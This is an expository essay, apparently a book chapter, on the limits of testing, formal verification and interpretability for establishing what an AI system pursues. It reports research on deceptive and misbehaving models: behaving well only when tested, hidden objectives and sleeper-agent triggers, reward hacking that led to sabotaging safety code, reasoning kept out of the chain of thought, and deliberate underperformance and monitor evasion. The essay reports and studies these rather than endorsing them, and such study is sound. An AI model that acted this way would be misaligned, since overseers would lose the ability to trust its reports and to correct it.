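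In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. To find out what it had learned to pursue, they then tested it with the coin in random places that it could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and made its way competently to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Dying or getting stuck would have shown a failure of capability instead.

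The raw success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports on an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, again with the coin always on the right. When the researchers then moved the coin around, the agent collected it in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The researchers think the difference may simply reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and picked it up only when it was on the way.

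These tests are good evidence that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but much weaker evidence about what it was pursuing. It may have been heading for the end of the level or for the wall, or it may just have learned a habit of moving right. To tell which, researchers would need to test it on levels that end on the left or have the wall somewhere else.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in more and more of the levels, and goal misgeneralisation became less likely. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level also went for coins placed anywhere else. This is encouraging because the agent had never seen a coin in the other 80 per cent. But its training was equally compatible with chasing coins near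 the end and ignoring all others, and the researchers had to test the agent to find out that it hadn't learned to do this.

The agents were small and the game was simple, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current systems acquire unintended goals. But the experiments show that the corridor problem can arise in ordinary training, without anyone designing an agent to have the wrong goal.

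### Systems that respond to signs of testing

Evaluation awareness means that a system's behaviour depends on signs that a test is under way. The system doesn't need to think "this is a test". It may have learned a correlation with the format of test questions, for example, in which case its good behaviour is merely fragile. It may also behave well in tests to serve an objective that it pursues at other times. These two cases can look the same throughout the test.

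Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a theorem about such systems. A hypothesis θ describes how a system would behave after every possible history of interaction, given whatever signal z tells it about the setting. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Overseers observe behaviour in only a finite set of histories.
- The possible hypotheses include some on which behaviour depends on z.
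- Two different hypotheses imply the same behaviour in every tested history, for every value of z that occurs in testing, but different behaviour elsewhere.

Therefore, no test confined to those histories can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of its questions and the system's answers, averaged over the signal. Each factor is the same under both hypotheses, so every record is equally likely under both.

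The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which could hold even for a system that paid no attention to signs of testing. The lamp objective already satisfied it. Evaluation awareness adds a reason why the usual remedy, more testing, may fail. If every new test has the same recognisable format, overseers never observe what the system does without that format, however many tests they run. Santos-Grueiro also showed with a small language model that a system can comply perfectly under explicit signs of testing and behave differently without them.

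The same paper gives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and real use. If a system is equally likely to be in either setting, then

largest difference in the probability of any action ≤ √(2I)

where I is the amount of information, in natural-logarithm units, that the system's observations carry about which setting it is in. Suppose the system can guess the setting correctly 60 per cent of the time from a single yes-or-no cue. Then I is about 0.02 and the limit about 0.20. If the system refuses some kind of request in 60 per cent of tests, it must refuse it in at least about 40 per cent of real cases. If it can always recognise a test, I is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.18, which is no restriction at all, since probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

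The formula gives overseers a reason to make tests resemble real use. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, they would have to ensure that the system could correctly guess whether it was being tested no more than about 50.5 per cent of the time. This is hard because the system sees the requests, and testers tend to ask for dangerous things more often than ordinary users do.

Tests can find failures and set limits on behaviour in the situations they cover. Santos-Grueiro's paper recommends that overseers also use evidence from inside the network to narrow down the remaining hypotheses. It does not conclude that a well-behaved system is probably deceptive.

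### What varied environments and short tests can establish

An overseer may learn more by choosing the situations in which the system acts. Amin and Singh (2016), as summarised by Armstrong and Mindermann, distinguish two reasons why a reward function may be unidentifiable. One is harmless, because adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes no preference. The other is that the observer has seen too few environments. The observer can overcome this by watching the agent act optimally in a set of environments that covers every possible rule for how actions change the state. Amin and Singh show that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments. Skalse and colleagues likewise expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity,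 and cite Cao and colleagues (2021) for this finding.

The assumptions are strong. The agent must act optimally, so that planning errors can't be mistaken for goals. It must also have the same reward function in every environment, and the observer must see its complete policy in each.

However, it could be enough for an overseer to establish that whatever the system ranks as best is also best by human standards, without knowing the exact objective. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call this exact value alignment and look for short tests of it. They assume that the robot is rational and that its reward is a weighted sum of features it shares with the human, such as the colour of the square it is on. The tester asks the robot which of two routes it prefers, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. A good test has just enough questions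 that a robot answering all of them correctly must have weights that lead to acceptable behaviour.

In one example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a green square. The human's reward is 50 for green, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square, which represents water. Two questions are enough to test whether the robot is aligned. To pass, it must prefer going to the green square over visiting more white squares, and prefer white squares to blue ones. Given the assumptions, no misaligned robot can pass.

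Brown and colleagues also tried approximate tests in a driving simulation, with a program standing in for the human. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72 per cent accurate. The mathematics assumes that the tester's preferences are consistent and fully known, but people's preferences are often inconsistent or only partly known.

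One of their theorems covers infinitely many environments with two test environments. They rescale the human's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Suppose some other state is worth 0.6. In the first test environment, the robot can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 55 per cent chance of the best state and a 45 per cent chance of the worst. It should stay. In the second, the chance of the best state is 65 per cent, and it should gamble. A robot that makes both choices values the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. Each test environment offers such a choice in every state, so the number of choices to check grows with the number of states.

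If the robot passes, its rescaled reward is within 0.05 of the human's in every state. With a discount of 0.9, Brown and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the robot's policy earns a total within 1 of the best achievable, where the largest possible total is 10. This holds in every environment with the same states and human reward, whatever the actions and their effects. For a chat assistant, nobody can list all the states or put the system into each one, let alone say what each is worth.

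The guarantee also depends on the robot being rational. Brown and colleagues prove that if overseers can only watch what a robot does, and can't assume that it is maximising anything, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment. A robot that chose at random between one right and one wrong action would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten checks. More checks make passing by chance less likely but never impossible, so they provide evidence of alignment but can't certify it.

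Even if the agent is rational, the tester has to know which features of the world its reward depends on. Suppose a tester lists the corridor's states by the positions of the agent and the coin, leaves out the lamp, and keeps it on throughout the test. An agent with the lamp objective will make every choice in the test correctly, but will still walk away from a coin in cell 1 when the lamp is off.

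## What computability and complexity results rule out

There are limits on what an overseer can establish about a system, even if they can read its complete code and don't have to rely on watching it. Computability theory studies which questions a procedure can answer given unlimited time and memory, and complexity theory studies how much time and memory the answers take.

### A puzzle followed by a forbidden act

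Suppose an assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The only rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. In the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, but it is safe if and only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved the conjecture either, so no gatekeeper can currently certify the program.

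Individual cases may be settled, but no gatekeeper can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever open a safe. For any program M, someone could write a new program that simulates M and opens the safe if M ever stops. The new program opens the safe if and only if M stops, so a gatekeeper that classified all such programs correctly could also determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this. If a procedure D could, someone could write a program that runs D on the program's own code, then runs for ever if D's verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "runs for ever". D's verdict would be wrong either way.

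Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output function has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and choose a program Q that has it. For any program M, write a new program that runs M, ignores the result, then does whatever Q does. If M stops, the new program has the same input-output function as Q, so it has the property. If M never stops, the new program runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. A procedure that could decide the property could therefore also decide whether M stops, which no procedure can do for every M. If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

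The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, just as researchers have proved particular sorting programs correct.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026), another preprint, points out that developers now connect language models to tools that run code, and that the combination can in principle carry out any computation. The theorem can therefore apply to the combination, even though a language model alone does only a limited amount of computation to produce each word. Restricting the model to approved tools doesn't solve the problem if one of them is a general-purpose interpreter (a program that runs other programs), because the model can give it a forbidden program as data.

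### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle also asks what happens if the gatekeeper must back every verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check. For the rule about the safe, every violation has such evidence. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, that number is enough, because anyone can run the program for 5,000 steps and check. The gatekeeper can therefore confirm every violation eventually, by running the program long enough. But no system of evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing some unsafe ones. If one could, the gatekeeper could search for evidence of safety and evidence of a violation at the same time and would always find one or the other, which would again let it determine which programs stop.

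For some rules, a finite record of a program's behaviour can confirm neither compliance nor violation. Suppose a program must eventually answer every customer. A finite record covers only finitely many customers, so it can't confirm compliance. It can't confirm a violation either, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer at the next step. The same is true of a rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it has received.

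For any sound set of rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that never opens the safe but that the rules fail to clear. The program searches for evidence that would clear it under those rules, and opens the safe if it finds any. Sound rules can't clear it, so it searches forever and the safe stays shut. The program consists of the code of the checker that applies the rules, plus an addition that is about the same length for any checker. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the additions were 938 to 949 characters long.

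These programs are contrived, so Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent broke the rule, and most of those did so almost at once. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent of those that broke the rule, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs and a 128-step test missed none.

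Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises for adversarial programs, not typical ones. His results support this for random programs, but he left out programs whose status he couldn't establish, and the hardest cases would be among those. Longer tests also didn't remove every error. For the rule about secrets, every test of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on their length. He examined the errors in two of the longer tests, and all of them came from programs that published the same endless report at different speeds for the two secrets.

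It is unclear what these rates imply for learned systems, which are neither random nor written to defeat a checker. But if developers train a system to pass a particular checker, training will favour any behaviour that passes, including behaviour the checker wrongly clears, so the low error rates for random programs would be a poor guide.

### Do the theorems apply to objectives?

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also a preprint, notes that a procedure can decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states by counting them. He argues that alignment still falls under the theorem because safety is about what a system does.

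"Never does X on any input" is a property of the input-output function. So is the behavioural claim that a system acts, on every possible input, as though it were maximising a particular function. An interventional claim is too, if the system learns about changes in the world through its inputs. A mechanistic claim is not, because the chess program that searches through moves and the lookup table that stores its replies have the same input-output function, yet only the chess program searches for winning moves. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the claim that a system contains a search for a particular outcome. It doesn't apply to selectional claims either, because two identical programs can have different histories.

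Mechanistic claims can also be hard to check. Consider a program that runs another program, M, and starts searching for ways to open the safe if M stops. Deciding whether the search ever begins requires deciding whether M stops, so Turing's result rules out a general procedure for deciding whether programs ever start to pursue an objective. But an overseer who noticed the search routine in the code could refuse the program. These theorems don't settle whether anyone can recognise such a routine in a neural network.

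### Why finite systems are still hard to check

In practice, memory and time are both limited. An overseer can always find out whether a program will open the safe within a set time by running it for that long in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

Pérez-Acle proved that a gatekeeper who has to be right about every program can't do much better than simulating each one for the whole period. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper's checking procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. Any verdict that leaves the program enough time to do this is wrong. He tested eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole period was right every time, and the other seven, including one that simulated half of it, were always wrong about the programs built to defeat them.

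Limiting a program's memory helps even less. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m states, so if it hasn't opened the safe after 2^m steps, it is repeating itself and never will. With 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10^90 steps. For AI agents with limited context, stored values and tool running time, Franco and Gershenson report that checking safety is possible but PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

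A network that turns an input into an output in a fixed number of steps always stops, but it can still be hard to check. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a small network with two of them:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose we want to certify that the output never exceeds 1. If x is below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the output is x. Above 1, both are on and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The network is linear in each case, so three easy checks prove the bound. But n units have up to 2^n combinations of on and off. Many combinations can't occur, like the one here with only the second unit on, but the number that can occur may still grow exponentially with depth.

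Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on an input that violates the property quickly confirms the violation. But no known method quickly finds such an input in every network that has one, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. So violations are again easier to confirm than compliance, even though the network always stops.

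Chat assistants use a different design, the transformer. The preprint *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues about idealised transformers in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text. Checking even simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

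Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results and don't show that every restricted system is hard to check. According to Agarwal, tools such as Reluplex and Marabou can in practice verify moderately large networks against limited kinds of specification.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal's preprint combines several of these limits into a trilemma. It claims that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all three of the following properties:

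- Soundness: it never passes a misaligned system.
- Generality: it passes every aligned system, and its guarantee covers every possible input.
- Tractability: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system. Doubling the size might multiply the time by eight, for example, but the time can't double with every added unit.

Agarwal describes three procedures, each of which achieves two of soundness, generality and tractability. Dividing a ReLU network's inputs into the regions where it is linear and checking them all is sound and general, but may take far too long. Checking only a bounded range of inputs is sound and tractable. Passing every system that scores above some threshold on a reward model is general and tractable, but some misaligned systems will pass.

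Two of these examples don't quite work. Agarwal says that checking a bounded range takes polynomial time for networks of a fixed size, but tractability depends on how the time grows as networks get larger. The same paper cites Katz and colleagues' result as holding even for bounded ranges. The reward model procedure may fail Agarwal's own definition of generality, because nothing ensures that every aligned system gets a high score. The trivial checkers that reject everything or accept everything would have been better examples for these two pairs.

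The more serious problem is with Theorem 1, where Agarwal claims that two networks can match on every possible input and still differ in alignment. Three of the four bodies of evidence for it concern systems that match only in training or testing. These are Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned objectives, the CoinRun experiments, and D'Amour and colleagues' research on models that do equally well in tests but behave differently in use.

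The remaining evidence, from work on causal abstraction, does concern networks that give the same output for every input but compute it in different ways. Agarwal infers that such networks can give different outputs when conditions change. They can't, because a change in conditions only changes which inputs arrive, and the networks match on all of them. Further training might make them diverge, but that is a claim about modified systems. It also wouldn't hold for Agarwal's main example of two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons, since ordinary training would change both in the same way.

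This problem carries over to the main theorem. It requires that alignment depend only on a system's input-output function, and also that alignment can differ between systems with the same function. No definition of alignment satisfies both conditions, so the theorem as stated never applies.

Part of the trilemma holds without Theorem 1. For ReLU networks and simple linear specifications, the result by Katz and colleagues rules out a procedure with all three properties, unless NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt. But Agarwal's claim to have found three independent barriers does not hold. The argument that finite evidence can't cover infinitely many inputs also assumes that the checker learns about a system only by trying inputs. A proof about a sorting program can cover infinitely many lists because it is based on the program's code.

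### The cost of agreeing on objectives

A certificate needs a specification, and the people who write it may disagree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a paper published at the AAAI conference, asks how much communication agreement takes. In the model, N agents, who may be people or AI systems, start with different beliefs about M objectives. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of each objective are within ε of each other. Nayebi proved that in some cases the number of bits they must exchange is at least

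c × M × N² × log(1/ε)

where c is a constant. Twice as many objectives need at least twice as many bits, and twice as many agents need four times as many. This applies even if everyone is honest, perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, but the formula alone doesn't show this because it grows quite slowly. With 10 objectives, 5 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives about 1,700 bits times the constant. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if people need a separate agreement about every possible situation. Nayebi proved a stronger bound for a broad class of protocols in which each message changes beliefs only gradually. That bound also grows with the number of possible situations, regardless of the number of objectives.

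These are again worst cases, with objectives and starting beliefs that Nayebi chose to make agreement difficult. He also proved that agreement is always achievable in this model, and gave an algorithm for reaching it. In a plain-language summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, he recommends agreeing on a few objectives that suit the task. For example, a coding agent needs to write complete, working and well-documented code, which doesn't require its users to settle questions of moral philosophy first.

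The bounds concern the resources needed to agree on a standard. Even if an AI system and its overseers agreed about every objective, that wouldn't establish that the system optimises for those objectives.

### Weaker guarantees

One reply to the impossibility results is to restrict what the certificate covers. Gumbau Mezquita reports an argument by Melo and colleagues (2025) that alignment becomes decidable if developers build only finite systems that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for a fixed system, but objects that one that rewrites itself may become something the certificate didn't cover, and that no procedure can certify in advance everything it might become. The objection is strong if the system can change itself freely. If developers control the changes, they can require a new certificate for each version before it runs, although the computational demands of checking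 remain.

Overseers can also certify safety for a limited number of steps. Nayebi's second paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, possibly altered by an attacker, will stay safe forever. But for any fixed number of steps, a randomised procedure can check safety in polynomial time. This is compatible with Pérez-Acle's result that checking can take about as long as running the program, because Nayebi allows the checking time to grow with the number of steps. Nayebi suggests repeating such short checks, each of which establishes safety only for the period it covers.

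Probabilistic claims take even less work to establish. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests that overseers draw at random from the inputs it will meet in use. A system that failed on 1 input in 1,000 would pass them all with a probability of 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. Overseers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a system that handles a million requests a day could still fail nearly a thousand times. The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and this assumption can fail if the system can recognise a test.

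The gain here comes from making a weaker claim, not from using randomness. Pérez-Acle shows that if a checker using random choices were right about every program at least two thirds of the time, it could be converted into a checker that was always right, which the theorems rule out.

### Systems built to be checked

A gatekeeper can refuse any program it can't prove safe and leave developers to write programs it can check, so it doesn't have to judge every possible program. Pérez-Acle gives several examples from existing software. The eBPF verifier admits an extension to an operating system's kernel (its core) only if it can prove the extension safe. With proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof that the recipient's machine can check. Both methods reject some safe programs.

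How many safe programs a check rejects depends on how crude it is. In Pérez-Acle's smallest models, which have three states, a rule that banned the forbidden instruction admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones. With five states, it admitted 47.3 per cent. Another of his tests covered all 483,641 possible programs of one to four instructions for a very simple simulated machine. More careful methods classified 98.2 per cent of these programs and made no errors.

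In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AI with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof need not establish what the system optimises for. If every action that passes verification has acceptable effects, overseers can rely on those actions without knowing why the system proposed them.

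The proposal is still far from covering general-purpose AI. The proof-based methods on Pérez-Acle's 2026 list apply to ordinary programs. Both eBPF and proof-carrying code are older than the proposal, so they are evidence that the approach can work, but not of much progress since 2024. The list also includes using a trusted AI model to review another model's code, but the evidence for that is empirical. Certifying single agents may not be enough either, since Franco and Gershenson found that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely together.

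The hardest part of proving a system safe may be modelling the world accurately. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. Everything known at the time suggests that the work is harmless, but a pathogen that relies on a very similar interaction may already exist unnoticed. If so, the same knowledge could help someone cause harm, and an error-free proof based on the original model would still certify the work as safe.

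## What inspecting a system's internals adds

The chess program that searches through moves and the lookup table that stores its replies play identically, but anyone who looked inside them would see the difference at once. Someone who looks inside a neural network sees only numbers, so interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent and how the network uses them. If they could do this completely, an overseer could recognise the agent that pursues the coin only when the lamp is on, even if the overseer never thought to test it with the lamp off.

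### How researchers look for a represented goal

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from them. To look for the coin in the corridor agent, they would record the activations h in many episodes, note where the coin was each time, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

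score = w · h + b

is high when the coin is on the right and low when it is on the left. If the probe also works on new episodes, the activations carry information about where the coin is. But the agent may not use that information, and an agent that avoided coins would need it too. Arghal and colleagues, who reconstructed grids from a language model's activations, couldn't reliably change its moves by altering the relevant activity.

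Probes take little computing power, so they are useful for monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses them as the first of several layers of monitoring. However, researchers have to decide in advance what each probe should detect.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require that decision. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

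h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training penalises activity, so most of the f's are zero for any one input. Researchers name a feature after reading the texts on which it is most active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found a feature in a Claude model that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it.

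Features are good clues to the concepts a network represents, but representing a concept is different from aiming for it. A feature for deception might be active because the model is planning to deceive someone, because it classifies the user as possibly lying, or because its input is a spy novel. The feature's name is also a person's guess based on a sample of texts.

Researchers change a representation to find out whether it affects behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that came closer to changing a goal. The network steered a mouse through mazes, and during training the cheese had always been near the top right-hand corner. The researchers found eleven channels (grids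 of activations laid out like the maze) that tracked where the cheese was. By changing the activity in these channels, they could often send the mouse somewhere else.

Steering the mouse by changing a representation inside the network is better evidence of a goal than a successful probe, because it shows the representation helps cause the behaviour. The conclusion covers only the mazes and changes the researchers tried, and they could only partly control the mouse. A large change can also push a network into a state it would never reach on its own, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

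Interventions can also test whether a model's good behaviour depends on it recognising that it is being evaluated. AllThings.How, a technology website, reports that Anthropic, Claude's developer, suppressed one model's internal representations of being evaluated, and that deceptive behaviour increased by more than in earlier models. If the report is accurate, tests without the intervention had understated the model's tendency to deceive.

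### Finding a goal and ruling out others

Mini and colleagues concluded that the maze network pursued different goals in different contexts, and that it represented the cheese redundantly, in several channels. A researcher who stopped after finding one of these channels would have correctly concluded that the network represented the cheese, but that channel alone would not have explained everything the mouse did.

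Researchers can show that a goal is present by finding one representation that affects behaviour in the right way, but to show that no other goal is present, they have to account for everything else in the network that could affect behaviour. Sparse autoencoders don't do this, because they only approximate the network's activations, and a goal could be in the part they leave out. A goal could also be inactive in every input the researchers examined. If the lamp was on each time they recorded the agent, they might find the representation of the coin and miss whatever controls the agent's behaviour when the lamp is off.

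*Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation* also assumes that a system can bring about a complex outcome only if it first has a corresponding internal objective, and that successfully deceiving an overseer requires such an objective too. Overseers would then have some time between when the objective appears and when the harm occurs. The post expresses doubt that these assumptions hold as stated. It also acknowledges that a capable deceptive system might disguise its objectives, so overseers would have to detect the intention to deceive before the system hid it.

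### An audit of a model with a planted objective

Researchers can test how well such methods work by giving a model a hidden objective and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

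The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. Some documents, for example, described reward models as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases. It also exploited the five left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned a general policy of seeking high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

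Four teams had three days to investigate the model. They did not know its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective.

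The result is partly a success for interpretability, but the three successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the biases the model was exploiting. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of the internals from that of the data, and with only one team in the other condition, it can't rule out luck.

The researchers then compared eight techniques, this time knowing the model's objective. Sparse autoencoders revealed features connected with reward-model biases, but a much simpler method also worked. The model had learned to conceal its objective when writing as the assistant, so they had it write the user's side of the conversation, where it disclosed much more. Another model may have learned to conceal its objective in both roles.

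### Automated auditors

Three days of work by a team of specialists is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate auditing. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave a Claude-based agent tools to question the model from the auditing game and examine its features. The agent identified the hidden objective in 13 per cent of single investigations. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

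These rates also show how much an overseer learns when an audit finds nothing. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective of this kind, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. After a clean result from the single agent, the chance is

0.10 × 0.87 / (0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90) = 0.088

or about 9 per cent. After a clean result from the pooled investigation, it is about 6 per cent. Even an auditor that caught nine in ten would leave a chance of about 1 per cent.

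*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test than a single planted objective, using 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including deference to users' opinions and secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. Tools for examining internals sometimes helped an automated investigator, but it did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the target. Some tools that worked well on their own were of little use to the investigator, perhaps because it had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results. Success also depended heavily on the training method. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

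### Do planted objectives resemble natural ones?

That last finding makes it hard to apply these detection rates to ordinary models. If two ways of planting the same behaviour lead to such different detection rates, an objective that nobody planted could be easier or harder to find than either planted version.

An earlier experiment raises the same doubt. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) studied models that others had trained to misbehave on seeing a particular trigger. A simple probe ranked a misbehaving case above a normal one more than 99 per cent of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that this result might reflect how the models had been trained. Training a model to do one striking thing on cue may leave an unusually clear mark in its activations.

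Some evidence concerns misbehaviour that nobody planted. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real training environments where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do things that the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary training on human approval made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in some more complex tasks.

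This is closer to what developers fear than a fondness for chocolate is, although the researchers supplied the information about cheating. The model behaved well in some settings and badly in others, which fits a loose collection of tendencies at least as well as a stable aim. An auditor looking for a single represented goal might therefore not find one.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, is much easier to read than activations, and models have written in it that they intend to cheat. Such an admission is good evidence, but if the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, overseers need to know how often the model writes down its aims before they can conclude much from that.

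In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and checked whether models mentioned a hint in their reasoning when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. These models are now old and the hints weren't goals, but the experiment shows that something can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

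Training can make the problem worse. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The news site Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra.

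OpenAI also told Astra to try to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and infers from this that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. These tests show what Astra can do under instruction, not what it is inclined to do. They still matter for claims about its aims, because an overseer who relies on the absence of suspicious reasoning is assuming that the model can't or won't leave such reasoning out.

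The same difficulty affects some of the encouraging results. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Astra may well have misbehaved less, but if the flagging process relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra wrote down less evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

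Astra's design may be part of the explanation. It uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

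By December, OpenAI's leaders were proposing that companies agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

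### What Anthropic claims about Claude Opus 5.5

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though none of these methods can rule out a hidden objective. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. This judgement is about harm rather than what the model optimises for, so it could be true of a model with a bad objective if the model couldn't do much damage or if other safeguards would stop it.

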